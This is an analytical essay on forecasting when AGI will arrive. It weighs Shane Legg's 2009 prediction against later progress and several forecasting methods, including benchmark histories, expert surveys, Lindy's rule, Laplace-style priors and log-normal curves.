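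**Large language models** are transformers that learn to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. OpenAI's GPT-2 was writing coherent paragraphs in 2019. GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion parameters, a hundred thousand times the number of connections in Hinton's digit network. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Training on missing words was an old idea, which Bengio, LeCun and Hinton trace to work by David Rumelhart and colleagues on toy data, and then by Bengio and colleagues on real sentences.

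Language models are the closest match to what Legg had described. A language model has many layers, works on sequences and generates new ones, so it is a hierarchical temporal generative model in the plain sense of the words. It also keeps the most useful idea from deep belief networks, which is to learn from plentiful unlabelled data first and then adjust to a particular task. But the cortex also handles sight and sound, and a substitute for that part took longer to arrive. In 2021 Bengio, LeCun and Hinton still described representing all the plausible ways a video might continue as essentially an unsolved problem. Text is easier because the next word comes from a fixed list.

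**Training on human feedback** brought reinforcement learning back in 2022. People compared a language model's answers, a second network learned to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model to give answers that the second network scored highly. OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used the same approach. An important forerunner was a 2017 paper in which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, again including Legg, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements.

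The first widely used **reasoning model**, OpenAI's o1, appeared in September 2024. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. It solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Three years before o1, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton had written that deep learning for tasks that need a deliberate sequence of steps was still in its infancy.

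Human feedback and reasoning models both support Legg's view that reinforcement learning belongs in AGI, but they are weaker support for TD learning in particular. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training a reasoning model. It had the model answer each question many times and reinforced the answers that scored above the average for that question, which requires neither V(s) nor a TD error.

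The order of events also differed from his sketch, in which reinforcement learning was the underlying system. Reinforcement learning on hard problems had to wait for the language model, the substitute cortex, because a reward carries very little information. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton estimate that even a label that picks one category out of a thousand conveys at most log2(1000), or about 10 bits, and a reward likewise conveys only a few. An untrained network that writes random symbols will practically never solve a mathematics problem, so it gets no reward to learn from. A language model that succeeds one time in twenty will produce about three correct answers in 64 attempts, and training can reinforce those.

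### Did a "proto-AGI" arrive within eight years?

Legg's 2011 prediction of a "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019 is easier to check. The usual candidate is Gato, which DeepMind presented in May 2022. Gato was a single transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It learned 604 tasks, mostly by imitating recordings of other trained programs, and on more than 450 of them it scored at least half as well as the expert it imitated.

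| Legg's requirement | Separate systems by the end of 2019 | Gato, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic vision | Yes | Yes |
| Basic sound processing | Yes, speech recognition | No |
| Basic movement control | Yes, in robots and simulations | Yes |
| Basic language | Yes, GPT-2 | Yes, but its replies were often shallow or wrong |
| Mostly learned | Yes | Yes |
| Solves simple new problems | In narrow areas | Partly |

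The last row is the hardest to judge. Gato succeeded about half the time at stacking blocks whose shapes were not in its training data, but it usually needed some further training on examples to do a new kind of task.

Legg's prediction was more than two years early, and even then Gato lacked hearing. People who defend the prediction argue that a determined team could have built something like Gato in 2019. That is plausible, since the transformer was two years old by then and Gato was small even by the standards of the time. But Legg predicted that he would see such a system, so his forecast also had to allow for what people would choose to work on. For a forecast made before the ImageNet result, this is a near miss, but it was too optimistic about a much easier target than AGI.

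### Which parts of the argument held

Legg's outline of the design has held up better than his choice of methods. The leading systems of the mid-2020s combine a large network that learns to predict its data with further training on rewards, which are recognisably his two parts. He was also right that machine learning would produce a substitute for the cortex before neuroscientists could explain the real one. The substitute arrived in 2019, just within his ten years, if GPT-2 counts, but some years late if it must also understand images and sound.

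None of the four methods he listed for the cortex fills that role today. This does little to weaken his date, because his argument needed only that some method would turn up. But it limits how much credit he deserves for being right that one would. "Fill the role of cortex" is also a loose standard. Several quite different systems could have met it at different times, and he set no test for it.

Anyone watching the methods Legg named would also have learned little about the date. Work on deep belief networks progressed until about 2011, and then researchers nearly abandoned them, just before deep learning took off. And Legg could not have known in 2009 whether his two parts were enough. Researchers still disagree about whether current systems lack other abilities, such as learning continuously from experience, and a forecast would have had to allow more time for each missing ability.

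## Does an unsolved AI problem take two years or ten?

In 2009, Legg guessed about a year for the brain's method of learning from reward and up to ten years for a substitute for the cortex. If one algorithm takes ten years instead of two, that eight-year error is almost half the width of his whole 90% interval, so it helps to look at one problem before adding several together.

### How long past problems took

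The table lists nine goals stated clearly enough for others to check. The time for each runs from when people set a public test, contest or prize to when a program first reached the goal.

| Problem | Test set | Solved | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching people on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests | 2019 | 2021 | 2 |
| Sorting ImageNet photographs as accurately as a person | 2010 | 2015 | 5 |
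| ARC-AGI-1, visual puzzles that each follow a new rule | 2019 | 2024 | 5 |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2019 | 2025 | 6 |
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | 2019 | 8 |
| Beating the world chess champion | 1980 | 1997 | 17 |
| Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence | 1994 | 2020 | 26 |
| Beating a Go professional without a handicap | 1985 | 2015 | 30 |
| Robot footballers beating the World Cup holders | 1997 | Open | 29 so far |

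A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes common sense to resolve. In "The jug didn't fit under the shelf because it was too tall", "it" means the jug, but if the last word changes to "low", "it" means the shelf.

The eight solved problems took a median of seven years and a mean of about twelve, but both figures depend on some debatable dates. Chess is counted from 1980, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered a prize. Counting from the late 1950s, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted a computer champion, would make the wait about forty years. Protein structure prediction is counted from the first CASP contest, in which teams predict shapes that laboratories have not yet published, but biochemists had been asking how to predict protein shapes since at least 1972. The end dates are debatable too. OpenAI's o3 model passed the target score on ARC-AGI-1, but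 it used far more computing than the prize rules allowed.

A larger difficulty is that such a list favors problems that already look solvable. People who build tests usually aim just beyond the reach of current systems, because a test on which every program scores zero can't measure progress. SuperGLUE is an extreme case. Its designers released it because programs had caught up with people on its predecessor in about a year, so they had good reason to expect the same to happen with the new test. An AGI design, by contrast, needs its missing parts whether or not they look ready to solve.

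The list also favours quick problems because it leaves out unsolved ones, which have no end date. Suppose researchers set ten problems in 2010, of which five will take four years and five will take thirty. Someone who looks up the solved ones in 2026 will find only the quick five and conclude that such problems take four years. The same effect makes recent progress look faster than it is. The three tests from 2019 took two, five and six years, but a test from that year could only make the list if it was solved within seven years. Adding the robot footballers raises the median from seven years to eight, and nobody can calculate the mean until that problem is solved.

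Both biases make AI problems look quicker to solve than they are. The table is therefore poor evidence that an unsolved problem will take two years, and even its median of seven or eight years is probably too short for a problem that nobody picked for being within reach.

### Milestones that researchers forecast in 2016

A list fixed in advance avoids the second bias because the failures stay on it. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published such a list in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016, they surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences and asked when AI would reach 32 milestones. They asked a random subset of at least 24 researchers about each milestone. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year, whether or not the lab chose to.

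| Milestone | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not met by 2023 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not met by 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2022 | Near miss in 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | About 2023 |
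| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Largely met by 2026 |

Most of the 32 forecasts were closer to ten years than to two. The median was between nine and ten years, and even the shortest, for Angry Birds, was three.

The researchers did well in the earliest gradings. Levermore (2023) estimated that they had expected about nine milestones to be reached by February 2023, and judged that ten had been. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gives an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers scored 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. Lengthening or shortening all their predicted waits by a factor of 1.5 made the score worse,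 which suggests that they had the overall pace about right. But they had expected too little progress in text and coding and too much in games and robotics.

The blogger Scott Alexander graded the same list in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and counted one more success, the history essay. He was impressed that the researchers had predicted it for 2023, "exactly right". The table above gives 2026 for the same milestone because Grace and colleagues averaged the answers to two versions of the question. Some respondents named the year by which a milestone had a given chance of being reached, and others gave the chance for a given year. The two versions should produce the same forecast, but Levermore notes that they didn't for human-level AI. Respondents who were asked when it would have a 50% chance of arriving said in 40 years, while those who were asked for its chance within 40 years said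 30%. Whether the essay forecast was three years off therefore depends on how the question was worded.

The forecasts later proved less accurate for mathematics. The researchers expected the Putnam milestone to take about 34 years, and when asked for dates, they typically gave it a 10% chance of happening by 2031. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, on which the best human entrant scored 90. AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026. The milestone for research mathematics is harder to score because it also requires a system to choose its own theorems, but the forecast of 2059 was clearly far too late.

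Angry Birds shows the opposite error, probably for a different reason. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) points out that academic teams, which have less computing power than companies, had won the game's annual AI contest in most years. The big labs may not have cared about it. DeepMind did care about StarCraft, and its program AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server in 2019, though it didn't beat the very best. A problem can stay unsolved for a long time without being hard if no well-funded group is working on it, so the time it takes to solve partly reflects how much interest it attracts.

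A repeat of the survey in summer 2022 is the best reason to distrust the numbers. Alexander found that nine milestones had arrived before the new median dates, and respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. The new forecast for poker was 2027, although a program had already won at it in 2019. ChatGPT met five of the nine milestones when it came out three months after the survey closed, and respondents had expected those five to take four to ten years.

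He suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right: about three for an easy problem, five to ten for a medium one and fifty for a hard one. The surveys were six years apart, so forecasters who always gave the same number of years would have moved their predicted date by six years, while those who expected a fixed date would not have moved it. The median shift was three years. If he is right, "ten years" from a researcher partly means "hard, but not impossible", and the respondents' preference for ten years over two is weak evidence about how long problems take.

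### Lindy's rule

Another approach uses only how long a situation has already lasted. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long alien civilisations might send out detectable signals, describes Lindy's law as the pattern in which a technology's expected future life is proportional to its current age. The version useful for forecasting gives a probability. If a state of affairs has lasted a years, the chance that it lasts more than t further years is

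a/(a + t)

Setting t equal to a gives a chance of one half, so the state has even odds of lasting as long again.

Alexander applied the rule to AI in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He was arguing against the claim that AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm, a family of methods as different from large language models as they were from what came before. The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years earlier, so a = 9 and the median wait for a comparable breakthrough is another nine years. The chance that the wait lasts at least t more years is 9/(9 + t), which falls to 75% at t = 3. Under this rule, even someone who thinks language models are a dead end should see a 25% chance of the next paradigm within three years. He repeated the calculation for deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

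His list also includes two more recent landmarks, chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and reasoning models (2024). Applying the rule to all four shows that the forecast depends heavily on which of them the next breakthrough has to resemble.

| Last comparable breakthrough | Median further wait | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 83% |
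| Training on human feedback, 2022 | 4 years | 33% | 71% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 53% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% | 38% |

Lindy's rule suggests two years if the missing piece is about as large as the step to reasoning models, and roughly ten if it is as large as the transformer. The rule doesn't measure the size of the missing piece, so anyone who uses it to argue for two years has to show on other grounds that the piece is small.

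The rule's justification is also weaker than it looks. The astrophysicist Richard Gott derived the same formula from the idea that nobody observes a thing at a special moment in its life. An observer who arrives at a random time has an even chance of arriving in the first half of that life, when more time lies ahead than behind. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, showed that this works only for an observer who doesn't know the thing's age. Once the age is known, the prediction depends on what the observer already believed about how long such things last. The formula is right only if the observer believed that the chance of surviving to a given age is inversely proportional to that age, so that a thing is half as likely to reach forty years as twenty. Caves concludes that the rule should apply only when a phenomenon has no identifiable time scale.

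He gives a baseball example. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917, so Gott's formula gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. If they had the same chance each year as any other club in a league of thirty, the probability was 1 − (29/30)^9, or 26%. They won in 2005. One win is little evidence for either estimate, but the second takes into account the number of clubs, which Gott's formula leaves out. Forecasts of AI should likewise use known facts about the research, such as how fast it is growing.

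### Starting from a low chance of success

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) adds a belief of this kind about how hard the problem was at the start. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much work the field was doing and that AGI had not arrived.

The simplest way to update on those failures is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a chance of success in the next year of 1/(n + 2) after n failed years. For AGI, it implies a 20% chance of success between 2020 and 2036. It also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a much lower figure, and his central choice is 1/300. After n failed years, the chance for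 the next year becomes 1/(300 + n).

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the chance for 2021 was 1/364, and the chance of another failure was 363/364. The chance of failing in all sixteen years up to the end of 2036 is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

because every number between the first and the last cancels. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4.2%.

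This is equivalent to Lindy's rule with 299 imaginary years of failure added to the 64 real ones. After a years of failure, Lindy's rule puts the chance of failing for another t years at a/(a + t), which here is 363/(363 + 16). Assuming a low first-year chance of success therefore has the same effect as assuming that the field had already failed for three centuries when it began. Without those extra years, Lindy's rule gives a 16/80 chance of success, the same 20% as Laplace's rule.

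The result therefore depends mostly on the 1/300, and Davidson calls all his arguments for it fairly weak. He listed 11 major technologies that scientists had deliberately set out to build, which took a median of 75 years, but the list included only successes, so he had to adjust for the missing failures. Unsolved mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in a given year, but he doubts that proving one is much like building AGI. He considers anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable, which gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. He deliberately left out how capable AI systems already are, because he wanted a starting point to adjust with other evidence.

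His rule can also describe a single missing algorithm. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, the chance of success within N − 1 years is one half. A median of two years needs a first-year chance of 1/3, and a median of ten years needs 1/11. To justify 1/3, someone would need a list of algorithmic problems, drawn up before anyone knew which were easy, and about a third of them would have to have been solved within a year. None of the solved problems in the first table were solved that fast, even though several were tests that researchers expected to pass soon.

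### Measuring how far a field has come

Researchers can also estimate how far their field has progressed towards human-level ability. Robin Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, began asking them in 2012 how far their branch of AI had come in the roughly twenty years they had worked in it. His own estimate, for methods based on probability, was 5 to 10%. At a constant rate, 10% in twenty years means the whole distance takes 20/0.10 = 200 years, of which 180 remain. At 5%, 380 years remain.

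The answers Hanson collected over the next five years varied widely. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Murray Shanahan 10% for representing knowledge, Claire Cardie 20% for natural language, and Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robotic grasping. Two people said programs for solving constraint problems, such as timetables, had reached human level twenty years earlier. Hanson asked about fields as researchers had defined them at the start of the period, because someone looking back can define a field to include only what worked. This was a sensible precaution against the same selection that makes the table of solved problems too optimistic.

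AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied Robin Hanson's arithmetic to the answers he had collected and got a median of 372 years from 2020. The same method gave 36 years for a similar question in the 2016 survey. Experience explains part of the difference. Answers from respondents with less than ten years in their field implied 24 years, and answers from those with at least twenty implied 142, although only eight respondents had that much experience. Two thirds of respondents said that progress was speeding up. If so, someone with twenty years in the field is including a slow early period in their average, and extending that average into the future overestimates the wait.

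Forecasts about language show how badly the method can fail. Cardie's estimate of 20% in 2013 implied another 80 years, and Henry Kautz's 10% in 2016 implied another 180, though he added that progress had accelerated noticeably in the previous five years. Programs matched people on the SuperGLUE language tests in 2021. Passing those tests is a narrower achievement than human-level language, but within two years chatbots could write a good history essay.

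Estimating what fraction of the way a field has come assumes that it advances in many small steps of similar size. According to AI Impacts, Hanson thinks AI progress is unlikely to come in jumps large enough for human-level AI to arrive without much warning. If a few large ideas matter most, a field can be 10% of the way along and one idea short of success. Hanson has kept to long forecasts. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he put AGI at around 2150 and recalled that he went into AI in the 1980s because of impressive demonstrations, which he says have appeared in every decade since 1950. That history is a good reason to discount a demonstration, but less of a reason to discount a program passing a test that researchers wrote down years earlier.

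If progress is constant, a researcher with twenty years in a field would have to say that it had come 91% of the way to human level (20/22) to imply a wait of two more years, or 67% (20/30) to imply ten. Nobody Hanson asked gave a figure above 20% for a field that had not already reached human level.

### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Alexander estimated the wait for one new paradigm, Davidson the wait for AGI, and Hanson the wait for a typical branch of AI to reach human level. A single algorithm should take less time than AGI, unless it is the only thing missing.

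Much of the remaining difference between estimates comes from the choice of reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar. A missing algorithm could resemble the transformer, a mathematical conjecture or a major technology, and these comparisons suggest waits from under ten years to more than a century. Legg thought that having the brain as an example made the search easier. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), a blog post responding to his forecast, argued that human intelligence is not algorithmic, so researchers would have no template and would probably need longer. Nobody has shown that the brain does anything an algorithm can't imitate, but the post was right that having an example to copy affects the estimate. Legg's design had an example for reward learning but, as he admitted, almost none for the cortex.

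Growth in the number of researchers can greatly shorten the wait for a solution. Suppose Lindy's rule applies to the total work done on a problem instead of to calendar years, so that the problem has even odds of lasting until the total doubles. If the number of researchers has long grown by 7% a year, the total doubles in about ten years. At 40% a year, it doubles in about two. Faster growth alone could therefore turn a ten-year problem into a two-year one. Davidson made a related change, counting percentage increases in the total work on AI instead of years, and his estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. When he counted increases in computing power, it rose to 15%.

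Later problems may also be harder, because researchers solve the easy ones first. Astral Codex Ten argues that a field's growth and the increasing difficulty of its problems usually cancel, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. That is a reason to use calendar years after all. The post also argues that AI has grown so fast that Lindy's rule is probably too pessimistic. This is plausible, but supporting it requires figures for how much harder the problems have become, and the post gives none.

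Forecasters also use different end points when they measure how long a problem took to solve, because years can pass between a good idea and a working system. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, by the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross, compared several famous AI advances and found that the key algorithm was on average about eighteen years old at the time of the advance, while the key dataset was less than three. DeepMind's Atari program used a variant of a 23-year-old algorithm and a collection of games that had been available for two years. Wissner-Gross suggests that a lack of data often held researchers back. The comparison has the same flaw as the table of solved problems, because people often assemble a dataset when they think a result is close. But it does show that the algorithm for an unsolved problem may already be published without anyone being able to tell that it is the right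 one.

ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Astral Codex Ten predicts that the next such delay will be much shorter, since most of those five years went into scaling up and the labs now own the computers. That seems right for a method that runs well on existing chips and learns from existing data. A method that needs robots or years of experience in the world would take longer.

Ten years is a better central guess than two for how long it takes to find the kind of algorithm Legg was missing in 2009. Two years fits problems that researchers chose because they were nearly solved, or a field whose total effort doubles every two years. But ten years is only a median. If a problem has already gone unsolved for ten years, Lindy's rule gives a 17% chance that it will be solved within the next two and a 33% chance that it will stay unsolved for more than another twenty.

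## How narrow can the range of dates be?

A missing algorithm with a median wait of ten years could easily take two years or thirty to find, and Legg's forecast depended on more than one such algorithm. He still put 90% of his probability between 2018 and 2036, an 18-year range that required a lot of confidence about when they would be found.

### Rebuilding Legg's curve

Legg published a mode, a mean and an interval, but no formula. He later said that the curve was log-normal, so the mode, the mean and a starting date are enough to reconstruct it. If the starting date is December 2009, when he published the numbers, the mode of 2025 is about 15 years away and the mean of 2028 about 18.

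A log-normal curve has two parameters. One is the median wait, M. The other is the width, s, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait. They fix the other two averages:

mode = M × e^(−s²)

mean = M × e^(s²/2)

Dividing the second by the first gives e^(1.5s²). For Legg, this ratio is 18/15 = 1.2, so s² = ln(1.2)/1.5, or about 0.12, and s is about 0.35. The median wait is 15 × e^0.12, or 16.9 years, so the median date is near the end of 2026.

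A width of 0.35 corresponds to a factor of e^0.35, or about 1.4. Under this curve, the odds are roughly two to one that the true wait is within that factor of the median, between 12 and 24 years. The 90% interval extends 1.645 widths on each side, a factor of about 1.8, and runs from 2019 to 2040. The curve implies a 44% chance of AGI by the end of 2025.

Legg's published interval ended in 2036, four years earlier. It is almost exactly as wide as this curve implies, but too early. A log-normal curve with 90% of its probability between 2018 and 2036 would peak in about 2022 and have a mean of 2025. His 2009 curve may have had a different shape, since he did not call it log-normal until a year later.

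His answers to an interviewer in June 2011 suggest much less confidence. Assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress, he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of having been developed by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, which were 7, 17 and 39 years away. The 10% and 90% points of a bell curve lie 1.28 widths from its middle, so the first two dates give a width of ln(17/7)/1.28 = 0.69 and the last two give ln(39/17)/1.28 = 0.65. Both are about twice the earlier figure. A curve this wide has a 90% interval from about 2017 to 2062.

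The two forecasts differ most on late dates. In June 2011 Legg gave a 10% chance that AGI would come after 2050, whereas the curve rebuilt from his mode and mean gives less than 1%. Six months later he described his forecast as unchanged, with the same mode and mean. He may have answered differently because the question was different, as the researchers surveyed in 2016 did. The June answers probably better reflect what he thought about late dates, because the interviewer asked about those dates directly.

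### What a late arrival does to the forecast

If AGI has not arrived by December 2026, the probability before that date has to be removed and the rest scaled up to 100%. About half of the narrow curve remains, with a new median of about 2031 and a new 90% interval from 2027 to 2043. The median of the wider curve from June 2011 moves further, from 2028 to about 2037, because more of its probability was in the distant tail.

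This calculation assumes that Legg's curve was right. A reader who was less sure should also ask whether the curve is still credible. Suppose that in 2009 the reader thought there was a 90% chance that the curve was right and a 10% chance that AGI would not come before 2050. Seventeen years without AGI would reduce confidence in the curve only to 82%, because under the curve a wait this long had even odds. If there were still no AGI in 2040, confidence would fall to 31%, because the curve is narrow enough to make a wait that long unlikely.

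### How the missing pieces add up

Could several uncertain waits combine into such a narrow range? Suppose three algorithms are missing, and each is equally likely to take two years or ten, independently of the others.

If separate teams work on all three at once, the date depends on the slowest of the three. AGI comes after two years only if all three are quick, which has a chance of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. The other 7/8 of the time it takes ten years. The range is narrow, in a sense, since ten years is close to certain.

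If each algorithm has to be in place before anyone can start on the next, the waits add up.

| Slow pieces out of three | Total wait | Chance | Date, starting at the end of 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 years | 1/8 | End of 2015 |
| One | 14 years | 3/8 | End of 2023 |
| Two | 22 years | 3/8 | End of 2031 |
| Three | 30 years | 1/8 | End of 2039 |

The average wait is 18 years, the same as Legg's. The standard deviation is 6.9 years, compared with 6.5 for his rebuilt curve. So a forecaster could have arrived at a curve very like Legg's from three quite uncertain problems, because slow progress on one is often offset by quick progress on another.

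That offsetting depends on the problems being unrelated. If one obstacle, such as a shortage of data, determines whether all three are slow or all three are fast, the total is either 6 or 30 years, with even odds. The mean is still 18 years, but the total can no longer be close to it.

The example also assumes that the forecaster knows how many pieces there are. Suppose there is an even chance of an unforeseen fourth piece, which would also take either two years or ten. In the sequential case, the mean wait rises to 21 years, the longest possible wait rises to 40, and the chance of waiting at least 30 years rises from 12.5% to 22%. The proportional increase is larger in the parallel case, where the mean wait rises from 9 years to 12 and the longest from 10 to 20. Researchers cannot work on a piece they don't know about, so they would probably start on the fourth only after combining the other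 three and finding that the system still did not work.

There is also no reason to expect a hard problem to be solved after ten years. It is more realistic to assume that each breakthrough has a constant chance of arriving in any year, so a few take very long. The range of dates then depends heavily on how many breakthroughs are needed. The next table keeps Legg's mean of 2028 and changes only the number of breakthroughs, which are made one after another.

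| Breakthroughs needed | Average wait for each | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 years | 2010 to 2063 |
| 3 | 6 years | 2014 to 2047 |
| 12 | 18 months | 2020 to 2037 |

Only the last row is as narrow as Legg's eighteen-year interval. Defending that interval on these grounds would require assuming about a dozen short steps, but Legg described two large parts and allowed up to ten years for one of them.

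Tyler did believe in many steps, and his talk on the number of insights contains the best argument for a narrow range. He pointed out that a long engineering effort is easier to predict than a sudden theoretical breakthrough, because observers can extrapolate from the progress so far. He compared machine intelligence with powered flight, which took a few basic principles and then a complex project to apply them. If the comparison holds, people might already have found the main insights, which are that intelligence is an adaptive learning process and that a large network of simple computing components can carry it out. He could not rule out a "magic bullet", such as working out how the brain's fairly simple cells are connected and copying them. But speech recognition had improved slowly and painfully for decades, and he expected the rest of AI to progress in a similar way, with an arrival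 date that was "relatively predictable".

Tyler acknowledged that flight could be a poor guide, because the problems engineers have already solved may be systematically simpler than the ones that remain. His list of remaining mysteries included attention, the brain's several stages of memory, and the emotions. He admitted that nobody yet knew how best to build the first two. Building them seems to require new ideas as much as engineering.

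Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, called the two kinds of work "grind" and "insight". People predict grind fairly well. Release dates for video games are often too optimistic but rarely absurd, even though making a game takes creative work. Insight is much harder to predict, and their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann published in 1859. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when such a problem will be solved, and its age suggested that it was not about to be. Lindy's rule would have given it about an 8% chance of being solved within fourteen years of their paper, and a proof found with AI settled it in November 2026.

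Armstrong and Sotala argued that AI was harder to predict than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians at least knew exactly what they had to prove. The uncertainty would be smaller if any one of several insights could lead to AI by itself, but a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming that. A forecast based on grind, or steady work, also has to show that no insight is missing, and Armstrong and Sotala found that people who predicted AI from the growth of computing power often skipped this step. Legg, by contrast, said openly that algorithms were missing, which made his narrow interval harder to defend.

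### The case for a narrow range

In the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg's own defence was that neuroscientists kept finding hints. Besides the brain's use of temporal-difference learning, he mentioned that the brain seems to switch between two ways of choosing actions, planning with a model of the world and relying on learned values. It also seems to reward itself for finding informative cues. He wrote that as such hints accumulate, the space known to contain a working design "contracts exponentially".

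If each hint halves the number of designs left to try, ten hints leave about a thousandth of them. This is a good argument for an earlier date, but it does less to make the date precise. Suppose searching the whole space would take between 40 and 160 years, and two hints cut it to a quarter. The search would then take between 10 and 40 years. The range has shrunk from 120 years to 30, but the latest date is still four times as far away as the earliest. To reduce that ratio, a forecaster has to know how many designs remain or how quickly researchers get through them, and Legg had no figures for either.

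His other defence was that the few people he knew who followed all the relevant fields roughly agreed with him, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample. He told another commenter that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no internet presence and left AGI out of their papers, for fear that other academics would think them cranks. If so, outsiders could not easily check his sample against a better one. Even if it was the best sample available, agreement among three or four of his friends can't support a 90% interval.

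### The case for a wide one

Shulman objected that equally well-informed people, such as Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed with Legg. When Legg dismissed Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, Shulman asked how much of it he had seen. Legg said he hadn't seen a lot. People had sent him a few example papers some years earlier, and the work he kept running into seemed shaky and speculative to him, "almost like philosophy rather than science". He thought the solid answers were coming from machine learning and neuroscience.

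Legg was largely right about where the answers would come from in machine learning. But he could not have been sure in 2009, and even a small doubt should have widened his range a great deal. Suppose an equally informed colleague had a median of 2060 and a probability curve twice as wide, and Legg had given a one-in-five chance that the colleague was right and he was wrong. The early end of the combined 90% interval would hardly differ from Legg's, but the late end would move from 2040 to about 2090. To keep the late end near 2040, Legg would have had to be almost certain that the colleague was wrong.

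In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen suggested that a reasonable person would put the chance of human-level AI within a century between 10% and 90%. He thought anything more extreme implied a deep understanding of how human thought works and how it compares with computers, which nobody had. Legg's interval left only 5% for dates after 2036, so he was more than 90% sure of AGI within 27 years. That is a far stronger claim than 90% within a century, the most Nielsen would allow. Nielsen counted the risk of a major setback to civilisation and Legg did not, but this explains only part of the difference, since Nielsen put that risk at a few per cent or more.

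One reader objected that Nielsen's method would give respectable odds to any outlandish event that people know little about. This is a fair objection to his lower limit, and he replied that people know enough to rule out some events, such as a teapot orbiting Saturn. The objection doesn't support a confident forecast, which needs more knowledge than a vague one.

Ignorance can also lead people into the opposite mistake. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) argued for a distant date in *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post that was partly a review of Kurzweil's 2005 book. His main reason was that researchers would probably have to answer vastly easier questions first, and they still could not. He knew the situation from his own field, where people can state a problem with perfect clarity and have no idea how to solve it. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem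 and the Poincaré conjecture, he wrote, but even the best of them could say almost nothing beforehand about how far off the proofs were. He saw nothing in the history of science to suggest that a field must be either failing or on track to reach its ultimate goal within a lifetime. Forced to guess, he said human-level AI looked like a slog of "many more centuries or millennia".

The guess does not follow from the argument, because if nobody can tell how far away human-level AI is, nobody can tell that it is far away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, made this point in the comments. He wrote that breakthroughs in basic research are very hard to time, and that people mistake their ignorance for evidence of distance because a problem always feels hard to someone who doesn't know how to solve it. When heavier-than-air flight was five years off, it still looked fifty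 years off or impossible. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia.

Robin Hanson also replied to Aaronson, in *Aaronson on Singularity* on the blog Overcoming Bias. He agreed that hand-coded AI seemed very far off, but expected people to run detailed copies of human brains on computers within about half a century. He thought that more study could substantially reduce the ignorance Aaronson described, and that few good academics tried because most considered the subject too silly.

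In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, Aaronson said that his "uncertainty was in the exponent", meaning that he did not know whether human-level AI would take tens, hundreds or thousands of years. Fifteen years later, in *On being wrong about AI*, he accepted most of the criticism. He wrote that he had taken his position for radical uncertainty but had put the burden of proof only on people who predicted a dramatic change. In his defence, he noted that Yudkowsky had not expected AI to advance by scaling up neural networks either, and hardly any experts had.

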